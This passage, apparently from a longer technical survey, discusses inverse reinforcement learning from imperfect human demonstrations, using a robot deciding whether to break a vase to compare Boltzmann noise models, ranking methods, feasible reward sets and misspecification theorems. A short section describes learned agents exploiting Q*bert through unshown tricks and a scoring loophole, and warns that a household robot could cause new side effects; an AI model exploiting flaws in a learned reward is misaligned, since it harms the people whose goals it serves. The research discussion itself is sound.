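The three trips are evidence that the vase is worthless if β = 0.5, but weak evidence that it matters if β = 0.2. The difference comes mostly from the breakage. At β = 0.5, someone who cares about the vase would almost never break it, so the breakage divides the odds that it matters by about 41, while each detour multiplies them by only 3.7. At β = 0.2, the breakage divides the odds by 3.6 and each detour multiplies them by 2.1, so the two detours outweigh the breakage.

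The robot's behaviour changes a little less than its belief. A robot that acts on the mean of θ takes the detour when the probability is above 0.2. Both probabilities are above that threshold, so it spares the vase in both columns. Once β exceeds about 0.55, the probability falls below 0.2 and the robot breaks the vase. At β = 1, a common default, the probability is only 0.03.

More data makes the disagreement worse. If she makes 30 trips in the same proportions, with 20 detours and 10 breakages, the probability that the vase matters rises to 0.87 at β = 0.2 and falls to about 1 in 70,000 at β = 0.5. Random slips average out over repeated demonstrations only if the robot is roughly right about how often people slip.

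Allowing only two values of θ exaggerates the flip. If θ can be any number, the value that best fits a two-thirds rate of detours is 2 + (ln 2)/β, which is 3.4 steps at β = 0.5 and 5.5 steps at β = 0.2. With either value, the robot would take the detour in this room. But in a room where the detour takes 4 extra steps, a robot using β = 0.5 would break the vase, while one using β = 0.2 would not. An error in β can therefore cause damage in a new room even if it made no difference in the room where the robot learned.

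### One best reward or a whole belief

Maximum-entropy IRL (2008) uses a closely related model but returns one reward instead of a belief over rewards. It looks for a policy whose average feature totals match those in the demonstrations. Since many policies match, it picks the most random one, which adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match. In the box example, this policy breaks the vase on one trip in three. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that this is equivalent to finding the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely under a Boltzmann-like model. The main difference from the earlier model is that the value of an action also allows for noise in the person's later choices.

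Beliaev and Pedarsani also prove that the resulting policy performs only as well as the average demonstrator, because it reproduces their feature totals, mistakes included. A robot can do better by optimising the inferred reward without the noise. With β = 1, the inferred value of the vase is 2.7 steps, so the robot takes the detour every time.

Bayesian IRL keeps the probabilities of all the candidate rewards, which a cautious robot needs to notice that a vase might matter. This takes a lot of computation because the robot has to work out the best behaviour under each candidate reward before it can calculate the Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues avoid the repeated planning by forming an approximate belief about the Q-values first. They then calculate the reward in one step, by subtracting the discounted value of the best action that can follow from the value of the current action. Their method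 is the first in Bayesian IRL to learn from raw images, including in two Atari games. It still takes β as given and assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal.

### Where β comes from

One way to measure β is to watch people pursue a reward the robot already knows. For example, someone could carry the box through a room without a vase, where the reward depends only on the number of steps. They would take the longer route on 27% of trips if β = 0.5 and on 40% if β = 0.2. Telling these two values of β apart reliably would take dozens of trips.

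*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of calibration in small grid worlds. For each simulated person, the researchers fitted β using 5 demonstrations for each of 4 known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from 5 more. When the demonstrations were very noisy, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true β. The fitted value also did better in a study of seven people steering with deliberately slippery controls. But calibration assumes that people can adopt a reward on request and make mistakes at the same rate when they return to their own goals. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult outside the laboratory.

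They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, and they explain why. If the person acts perfectly, the true reward is among the best explanations of their behaviour at any β. If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward shrinks exponentially as β grows, so a robot that assumes too high a β treats the mistake as a deliberate choice. In the box example, a person who cares about the vase breaks it 17% of the time at β = 0.2, 1.8% at β = 0.5 and 0.03% at β = 1.

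Their advice is to guess a low β when in doubt. For side effects, this is only as safe as the robot's starting belief, because a robot that assumes a very low β learns almost nothing. If it starts with even odds on whether vases are worthless, it keeps taking the detour. If it starts out 90% sure that they are worthless, it keeps breaking them no matter how often people walk around them.

The robot could instead try to learn β and the reward together. In general this fails, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that estimating β requires a reward known in advance for calibration. The box example avoids this problem because the robot knows that each step has a reward of −1, which fixes the scale. If the robot initially gives β = 0.2 and β = 0.5 equal probability, then after the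 three trips it assigns a probability of 0.47 to the vase mattering and considers β = 0.2 three times as likely as β = 0.5. After 30 trips in the same proportions, it has almost ruled out β = 0.5, and the probability that the vase matters is 0.87.

A single β may also be too crude for one person. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering β for individual answers when cognitive biases are likely to distort judgement. It deals with people comparing language model outputs, but the same idea could apply to demonstrations. For instance, a robot might use a low β for someone's first minutes with an unfamiliar controller, given some independent way to detect when people are unreliable.

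When demonstrators are very noisy, it may be better to ask them to compare two options instead. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that the robot learned more from demonstrations than from comparisons when people were reliable, but less when β was low. A noisy person can demonstrate many uninformative behaviors, whereas a well-chosen comparison gives them only two options.

### Several demonstrators of unknown skill

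When demonstrations come from several people, differences between them can help reveal who is skilled. Beliaev and Pedarsani give each demonstrator their own β and their own distortion of a shared reward. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the shared reward and estimating each person's parameters. People with a higher β have more influence on the estimate of the shared reward, and a person's β falls when the model of them outperforms their demonstrations.

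In a grid world with five simulated demonstrators, this improved on maximum-entropy IRL by an average of 30% across 121 combinations of noise and distortion. In a simulated lunar-landing task with noisy and distorted demonstrations, the learned policy scored 1.28 times as much as the best demonstrator, while a similar algorithm that treated all demonstrators alike scored 0.68 times as much. The evidence from human demonstrators is weaker. The method benefited from combining recordings of human Atari players with demonstrations from a trained program, but the human recordings were almost useless alone, partly because their colours and frame rate did not match the simulator's. The test therefore mainly measured how well the method copes with mismatched data.

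The method isn't guaranteed to recover the true reward. It could explain everything by giving each person a separate distortion and setting the shared reward to zero, so Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large distortions. The method also assumes that everyone has the same underlying goals. If one person in a household treasures the vase and three others are indifferent, it can only represent this as an error by somebody.

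*Imitating the Imperfect* models skill differently, as the share of a person's recorded actions that come from an optimal policy. It trains a classifier to predict who produced each action. When people differ in skill, these predictions contain information about which actions are optimal. In tests with six simulated demonstrators, the errors in estimated skill were below 0.004 when the optimal shares ranged from 10% to 90%, but between 0.03 and 0.13 when all the shares were between 5% and 15%. In the second case, only 43% to 79% of the actions that the method initially labelled optimal really were. Having the learner practise in the simulator raised this to at least 88%.

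The method can't identify the good group of actions from the recordings alone, because swapping the labels "optimal" and "suboptimal" explains the data equally well. An expert has to check a few actions, though one check was usually enough. The simulated data also fitted the method's assumptions closely, because every demonstrator mixed actions from the same good policy and the same bad one, whereas real people make different kinds of mistakes.

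Other methods weight each demonstration by confidence. Some need a person to supply the weights, while others estimate them from how easily a classifier can distinguish the demonstrations from the learner's own behaviour. The weights can determine which reward the robot infers. For example, if someone marks the breakage as half as trustworthy as the detours, the robot takes the square root of the breakage's likelihood. At β = 0.5, this raises the probability that the vase matters from 0.25 to 0.68. However, whoever sets the weights must already know that the breakage was probably a mistake.

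### Ranking the demonstrations

Someone who can't perform a task well may still be able to tell which attempts went better. Two methods from 2019 use such rankings to infer a reward that can lead a robot to outperform the best demonstration. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* presents the earlier one, T-REX, which trains a neural network to assign a reward to each state so that better-ranked demonstrations receive higher totals. If two demonstrations have predicted totals J₁ and J₂, the model assigns a probability of exp(J₂) / (exp(J₁) + exp(J₂)) that the second is better. This is again the Boltzmann model with β fixed at 1, but the noise is in the ranking instead of the behaviour.

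With 12 ranked demonstrations per game, T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. These figures are the best of three training runs. In Hero it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. In a simulated hopping task, the method tolerated about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order. When online workers supplied the rankings, ordering between 63% and 88% of the pairs correctly, it still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

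*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for a person to do the ranking. Its method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator. It then replaces a growing share of the policy's actions with random ones and ranks the results from least to most random. This assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise makes performance worse. D-REX outscored the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The margins were 77% and 418% in two simulated robot tasks, and averaged 39% in the Atari games other than Q*bert.

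Brown and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator. The demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible reward must exceed an error term for imperfect planning plus 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the learned reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that multiplier is 200, so the guarantee requires either a very accurate learned reward or a rather poor demonstrator.

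Whether these methods learn to avoid side effects depends on what the ranking measures. If the demonstrator walks around the vase, adding random steps will cause more breakages, and D-REX will correctly learn that breaking it is bad. But if the demonstrator knocks it over on every trip to save time, random steps may break it less often, in which case D-REX will learn that breaking it is good. A person who ranks trips by speed would cause the same error in T-REX.

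A robot that goes beyond the demonstrations can also end up in situations where nobody has checked the learned reward. In Q*bert, T-REX scored 32,346, while the best demonstration scored 800. It did this by repeatedly tricking an enemy into jumping off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. D-REX exploited a known loophole in the same game that gives almost unlimited points. These count as successes because the score was the goal. In a house, a robot that finds an unexpected way to get a high reward from an imperfect estimate could cause a new side effect.

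### Failures as evidence of what to avoid

In 2016, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson extended maximum-entropy IRL to use demonstrations labelled as failures. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), their method still matches the feature totals of successful demonstrations, but adds a term that favours policies whose totals differ from those of the failures. It focuses first on finding good weights for the successes, then on the failures. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adapts the approach to neural networks and gradually changes how strongly failures affect the reward.

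The original method requires labels and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The labels do not identify which feature made the attempt a failure. In the box example, the failed trip differs from the successful ones in that it broke a vase and took only 4 steps, so the robot might conclude that short trips are bad. A failure in which the person took the detour but clipped the vase with the box would be more useful, since only the vase would distinguish it from a success.

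Labels also make the conclusion less sensitive to β, because the robot no longer has to infer from the choice alone whether the breakage was intentional. Suppose people report regretting a breakage 90% of the time when the vase matters and 10% of the time when it does not. A report of regret then multiplies by 9 the odds that the vase matters. After the three trips, this raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.75 at β = 0.5, and from 0.55 to 0.92 at β = 0.2.

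(The word has another meaning in research on language models. *Learning from Failures* (2025) uses it for pairs of answers whose ranking is ambiguous or that the learned reward puts in the wrong order. The failure there belongs to the learned reward, and no demonstrator has done anything wrong.)

### Bounding the mistakes instead of modelling them

All these methods need some account of how mistakes arise. A different approach specifies only how much reward the person's mistakes could have lost, and keeps every reward consistent with that, which together form the *feasible reward set*. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines this set for a demonstrator whose shortfall lies within a known range. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal.

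They describe each person's behaviour by an occupancy d, which records the discounted share of time that the person spends on each combination of state and action. The average reward is then r·d, and the person's shortfall under a candidate reward r is

SubOpt(r, d) = max r·d′ − r·d

where the maximum is over every occupancy d′ that some policy could produce. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared upper bound εₖ on this shortfall. A reward stays in the set only if it puts every demonstrator within their bound. The bound says nothing about why the person fell short, so it covers ignorance and bad habits as well as random slips.

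In the box example, the shortfall is measured in steps per trip. If the vase is worthless, the woman's three trips average 5.33 when the best possible is 4, a shortfall of 1.33. If it matters, they average 8.67 when the best is 6, a shortfall of 2.67. With a declared bound of 3, both values of θ remain possible. If a second person with a bound of 1 always takes the detour, only θ = 10 remains, because with a worthless vase this person would be wasting 2 steps per trip, more than the bound allows.

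But the choice of bound can determine the answer, just as the choice of β can. If the first person's bound were 2 instead of 3, her trips alone would imply that the vase was worthless. A Boltzmann model with the wrong β for someone's skill makes the true reward less probable, but a bound that is too tight rules it out, and further demonstrations can't correct the error.

#### What the method guarantees

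The guarantees of Kim and colleagues assume that no declared bound excludes the true reward. The set of remaining rewards can then only shrink as demonstrators join, and it shrinks whenever a new person's shortfall would exceed their bound under at least one reward still in the set. Two further theorems limit the error, measured as how badly the truly optimal policy could perform under any remaining reward. Zero error means that this policy is optimal under every remaining reward.

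One limit on the error comes from averaging the demonstrators' occupancies with suitable weights. The error is at most the distance from this average to the optimal occupancy, plus the average of the demonstrators' bounds with the same weights. So people with complementary weaknesses can be informative as a group.

The other theorem requires enough variety among the demonstrators, but they need not be nearly optimal, individually or on average. For each seriously wrong reward, there must be a demonstrator whose declared bound is almost exactly right and who would look worse, relative to the optimal policy, under the wrong reward than under a correct one. That demonstrator's bound then rules out the wrong reward. A finite number of suitable demonstrators is enough, but nobody can check that a particular group qualifies without knowing the optimal policy.

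Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which older methods fail and theirs does not. In one, people who always choose the wrong action outnumber a nearly perfect demonstrator, and maximum-entropy IRL infers that the wrong action is better. The construction fixes each person's β in advance and keeps it above zero, even for people whose declared bound allows them to be as bad as possible. A method that could set their β to zero would ignore them. In another, a ranking method is given comparisons in which one excellent and two mediocre demonstrations each beat a terrible one, but no comparison between the excellent demonstration and the mediocre ones. It assigns all the reward to the usual behavior in the mediocre demonstrations.

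#### Experiments

The main experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the journey to a goal. Demonstrators knew some of the portals and otherwise acted optimally. In one condition, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was an expert. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, which no other demonstrator knew. The figures show how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps. Lower is better.

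| | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second condition is more impressive because none of its demonstrators was close to being an expert. Maximum-entropy IRL barely improved, since most demonstrators walked past any given portal and the method treated common behaviour as preferred. A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a slightly wrong one 75% of the time with all five demonstrators, and 70% on average over groups of one to five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than chance.

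The comparison somewhat favored the new method. In the grid experiment, Kim and colleagues set β to 1 for everyone without fitting it, a practice Ghosal and colleagues warn against. A fitted β might have narrowed the gap, though it would not have identified which portals the demonstrators had missed. No human gave demonstrations in either experiment.

The largest practical problem is choosing the bounds. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data, but a robot that doesn't know the reward may have no way to measure performance. Loose bounds also leave useless rewards in the set, including one that values everything equally. To choose among the rewards in the set, the method picks the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline such as random behaviour. In the box example, this would select θ = 10 if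 both values were still possible, because the woman took the detour more often than if she had tossed a coin. An optional extra constraint counts against behaviour that no demonstrator showed. This would make a robot more likely to avoid unfamiliar actions, including some harmless ones.

### Signs that the assumption is wrong

The simplest check is to repeat the inference over a range of plausible values of β, or of the declared bounds, and see whether the robot's choice changes. In the box example, the choice after three trips is the same for every β below about 0.55, but after 30 trips in the same proportions, β = 0.2 and β = 0.5 lead to different routes. A robot that reported only its final probability would look more trustworthy after 30 trips than after three, even though its choice had become more dependent on β.

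It also helps to compare the model's predictions with what the person did. At β = 0.5, the model predicts about 8 detours in 30 trips if the vase is worthless and about 29 if it matters. She took 20, which fits neither prediction. Bayes' rule still overwhelmingly favours one explanation, because it compares the explanations only with each other.

Wrong bounds can be easier to detect. If the first person's bound is 2 and the second person's is 1, no value of θ satisfies both, so the robot can tell that at least one bound is wrong. *Imitating the Imperfect* estimates each demonstrator's skill and restarts if the estimates are nearly identical, since this usually means that the algorithm has become overconfident and failed to distinguish the demonstrators. This check would also reject a correct answer if the demonstrators really were equally skilled.

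All of these checks detect inconsistency, so they would miss the person who breaks the vase on every trip from a mistaken belief that the detour is blocked.

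## When mistakes are systematic

A woman carries the box by the short route on every trip and breaks the vase. She would mind, but the box hides the vase from her and she never finds out. Her neighbour, who thinks the vase is worthless, makes the same trips. With β = 0.5, the Boltzmann model divides the odds that the vase matters by about 41 on each trip, so after three trips by either person the robot puts the probability that it matters at about 1 in 67,000. Assuming that people are noisier, with a lower β, only delays this. With β = 0.2, the probability falls to about 1 in 330,000 after ten trips.

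The robot does better if it allows that she may not have noticed the vase. Suppose it gives this a probability q and starts with even odds on whether the vase matters. After enough trips, it can rule out that she has noticed the vase and cares about it. Either the vase is worthless, or it matters and she hasn't noticed it. Both explanations predict the same trips, so their relative probability never changes, and the probability that the vase matters settles at q/(1 + q). The robot takes the detour if this is above 0.2, which requires q to be above 0.25. Its decision therefore depends on the value of q it started with, however many more trips it observes.

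### Any behaviour fits any reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the problem is general. It describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill, bias and ignorance. The robot observes only the resulting policy π. The paper assumes the robot knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so that the result doesn't depend on a shortage of data. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π.

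For any reward at all, there is a planner that ignores it and outputs π anyway, so every reward is compatible with everything the person does. Here are five explanations of the woman's trips:

| How she chooses | What she values | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Speed, but not the vase | Take the short route |
| Well, except that she overlooks vases | Speed, and the vase even more | Take the detour |
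| The same way whatever she values | Nothing | Anything |
| By taking the highest immediate reward | Doing exactly what she does | Copy her |
| By taking the lowest immediate reward | Doing anything else | Anything she would not do |

If the robot can't rule out any reward, it can't put a useful limit on the damage either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward is at least half the worst possible regret.

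The last three explanations look silly, and the usual remedy is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Their argument that this doesn't help has four steps:

1. Applying p to R gives π, so any program for a compatible pair becomes a program for π with a short addition. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
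2. A short addition to a program for π is also enough to produce each of the silly pairs. For example, one of them needs only a reward of 1 for the action that π picks and 0 for every other action.
3. The silly pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations available.
4. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it back, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. So the true explanation always has a rival of similar complexity in which the person wants the exact opposite.

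The case against Occam's razor also requires the true explanation to be more complex than the silly ones, which is a conjecture. They point out that a realistic account of human bias would need a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People in different cultures also judge rationality differently, and how people judge their own values can depend on the order of the questions. Another weakness is that the four steps assume a "reasonable" programming language, because somebody could invent one in which the true explanation is a single character. The fourth step doesn't depend on the conjecture, though, and it is the most worrying for a robot that has to decide whether somebody wants a vase kept or broken.

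Science also has rival theories that make identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the theorem's authors, uses the example of two theories of gravity. No data will ever change their relative probability, but this does no harm because either theory predicts equally well. Preferences are different because the robot acts on them. The first two explanations in the table predict the same trips by the woman, but what the robot should do with the vase depends on which explanation is right.

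### Modest assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the task is hopeless. People judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few will be enough. CIRL already makes a strong one, because its solution has the human follow the best available policy. This assumption avoids the theorem, but it is false of the woman with the box.

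Evidence about how a person decides could also help. In one example, a poker player named Alice has a very strong hand and must call or fold against Bob, who is betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have judged from his manner that he will. Both explanations fit her action but imply opposite rewards, and her reasoning would show which is correct. Interpreting that reasoning would require knowing what its parts refer to, which is easy in a program with labelled variables and very hard in a brain.

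*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether modest assumptions are enough in practice. It assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions: that the robot knows the person's reward in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal.

Their twelve simulated demonstrators moved around 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the chance of slipping. Half of them also chose their actions with some randomness. A neural network learned how each one planned. Under the first assumption, it trained on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. Under the second, the researchers trained it to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted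 the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behavior.

A robot using the inferred rewards collected 90% of the available reward on average with the first assumption and about 86% with the second. It collected 80% under the assumption of a Boltzmann demonstrator and 67% under the assumption of an optimal one. When the researchers removed the optimal starting point from the second method, the robot collected less than 3%. Yet this version correctly predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. As the theorem implies, a model can predict behaviour well while inferring a useless reward.

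Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the demonstrator's biases gained less than was lost by planning with a neural network, which plans imperfectly. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner led to 98% of the available reward and the learned planner to 87%. But when the demonstrator was noisy, the same exact planner led to only 9% and the learned one to 91%, so which planner is better depends on the demonstrator. The data requirements are a bigger obstacle in a home, where nobody will supply thousands of demonstrations with known rewards.

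### Why more data does not settle it

Paul Christiano made a related argument informally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined a robot with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought this problem was far from solved, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

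Christiano argues that a robot that only has to match an expert can copy them without inferring their goals. To do better than the expert, it has to know which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes and leave those out. Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of the woman's behaviour includes breaking the vase, so greater accuracy doesn't help the robot identify that as a mistake. Christiano therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair", and doubts that it is any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

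He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational. These models may still fail for side effects, even in a task that looks as narrow as carrying a box across a room, because side effects are by definition outside the task. People may be close to optimal at moving boxes but much further from it in how they treat the things a box might hit.

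In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans identify three things about a person that a robot can get wrong. Two of these are the actions available to the person and the information they have. A robot that doesn't know a large box won't fit round a corner on the detour will infer that the person chose to break the vase. If someone walks to a café for a drink but it has already closed, a robot that assumes they knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk.

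The third is the person's *long-term plans*. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of their days correctly, and may do better than a model with the right goal and a few small errors. Similarly, with side effects, a robot can be wrong about the vase and still predict almost everything the person does, because very little of a day's housework takes place near the vase.

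Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task, cares about it, and leaves it until the last day. One model assumed that the person was optimal apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finally did the work, the model treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it started. A second model allowed that the person might give too much weight to the immediate future, and it never assigned a high probability to the person not caring. This model only had to include the right bias as a possibility, much as the robot in the box example needs a large enough q.

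### When a bias helps

A biased demonstrator can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one, if the robot models the bias correctly. An expert takes the detour whether the vase is worth 3 steps or 30. Someone who chooses noisily, with β = 0.2, breaks the 3-step vase on 45% of trips and the 30-step vase on fewer than 1%, so the robot can infer how much they value the vase from how often they break it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that in some problems perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while Boltzmann behaviour reveals it completely.

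They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and the illusion of control. In small random environments, seven of the eight led to better inference than rational behaviour, if the bias had a suitable strength and the robot modelled it correctly. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, far-sighted drivers merged between two cars whatever speed they preferred, so the robot learned almost nothing from them. Short-sighted drivers who valued speed enough left the road to overtake, and watching them removed about half of the robot's uncertainty on average.

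When the robot instead treated biased people's mistakes as random, it could do worse than if it had ignored them and kept its starting belief. The same is true of the woman with the box. Her trips carry no information about her opinion of the vase because she hadn't seen it. A robot that knew this would stay at even odds and take the detour.

The robot may not need an exact model of a person's bias. Chan and colleagues found that knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often much better than treating mistakes as noise. Even modelling short-sightedness incorrectly worked better than leaving it out. They suggest training people to act irrationally when they demonstrate, to make their behaviour more informative. That seems ill-suited to learning about safety, given what the informative drivers did. These tests used simulated people whose biases the researchers chose, whereas a real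 person has several biases at once, including some that nobody has described.

### How much a small error matters

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that it does in some cases but not in others. They measured the model's error as the KL divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and those the robot assumes.

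Hong and colleagues' negative result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person who behaves as closely to the model as required, yet the squared error in the reward inferred from their behaviour is more than half of the largest possible value. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and higher numbers are better when θ is higher. The person fits the model except that, when θ is close to 0, they greatly overvalue a tiny range of numbers near 1. The robot sees them pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. The range can be as narrow as desired, so the model can be almost perfect. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since the bias has to fall exactly on the actions in the data.

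Their positive result is a bound:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Here θ̃ is the inferred reward, θ\* is the true one, and the average is over the situations the person actually encounters. The constant c, which must be positive, measures how sharply the probabilities of actions depend on θ. The exact condition is strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it can't become attractive again. Even a simple navigation task can violate this condition. In an example from Hong and colleagues, going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

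The condition also excludes the woman who never notices the vase. She behaves the same way whatever the vase is worth to her, so no positive c exists and the theorem gives no limit on the error. The theorem applies only to people whose behaviour responds to their values, even if biases distort that response.

The experiments were encouraging within these limits, since small errors in the model of the person went with small errors in the inferred reward. In three small grids, the robot had to infer the value of reaching a goal from simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping or were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, it had to infer the landing pad's location from pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning.

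Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then mixed increasing amounts of it into a near-optimal model of the player. The robot's estimate of the landing pad's position improved as the mixture approached the human policy, with no sudden failures. This is useful evidence from real mistakes, but the robot had only one number to infer, and the researchers improved the model by mixing in the correct one, which people trying to improve a model of human behaviour don't have.

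#### Which errors each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors do no harm, given unlimited data. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Harmless for the best policies | Harmless for the full ranking |
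|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | No error | No error |
| Boltzmann | Any error, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

Maximum causal entropy is a form of the maximum-entropy model for sequential decisions. The Boltzmann model tolerates mistakes best, which is a reason to use it for people who usually act correctly. It fails for the woman with the box because her most common action is the wrong one.

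A robot that uses the wrong β can still break a vase, because the theorem lets all rewards scale together, while the robot in the box example keeps the penalty for each step fixed at 1.

In all of the models, any error in the discount factor γ or in the person's understanding of how actions change the world, however small, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves this by measuring the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. Even with a tiny error, the difference between the inferred and true rewards can be 0.5. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that small errors of this kind would do little damage.

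This happens because many strange rewards affect behavior at one discount factor but not at another. Suppose a reward gives 990 for entering a doorway and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If γ is 0.99, the two cancel, so a robot that assumes 0.99 can't tell whether the person's reward includes them. If γ is really 0.98, the later penalty counts for only 980, and every visit to the doorway has a net reward of 10, as much as the vase is worth. With larger amounts, the net reward would outweigh everything else in the room.

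Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about the same parameter, γ, with a bound on the divergence that grows in proportion to the error in it. But the bound can be very loose. In their own grids, confusing a γ of 0.97 with one of 0.98 gives a bound of 500. By comparison, the woman's choice of route has a divergence of only about 4 from the Boltzmann model with β = 0.5, even though that model is completely wrong about her.

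The deeper disagreement is over which rewards to consider. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, and they measure the distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate object that the best fit is rarely unique, and that two rewards can have very similar parameters and still rank all policies in opposite orders. They allow almost any reward in their negative results, including the doorway, and acknowledge that restricting the rewards might avoid some of those results. A CIRL robot whose θ covers only steps and vases can't represent the doorway, so it is better protected, but this protection weakens as the designer adds features to cover more side effects.

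The 2026 method of Kim and colleagues bounds a person's mistakes instead of modelling them. It is safe with the woman only if somebody already suspects how badly she may be doing. If the vase matters, she loses 8 steps per trip, so a bound below 8 rules out the true value of θ, while a bound of 8 or more keeps both values possible.

### People without a utility function

All of this assumes that the person has a reward function to find. Christiano suspected that progress in cognitive science might show that the question "wasn't well defined". *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that it isn't, drawing on Isaiah Berlin's view that human values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function puts every outcome on a single scale, so on this view it must misrepresent anyone who holds such values. Spizzirri names assistance games among the methods that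 make this mistake. Choosing to estimate a utility function already assumes something about values that the data can't test.

People's choices can also be inconsistent in simpler ways. Someone might save the vase rather than the mirror, the mirror rather than the lamp, and the lamp rather than the vase. No utility function fits all three choices, but a robot that saw only two of them would find a utility function that fits both.

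The best reply is that the robot doesn't need a complete ranking. It can keep several objectives separate and discard only the options that another option matches or beats on every objective. Spizzirri answers that this only postpones the problem, because the robot must eventually act. It will then have to weigh the objectives against each other, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which is impractical on a large scale.

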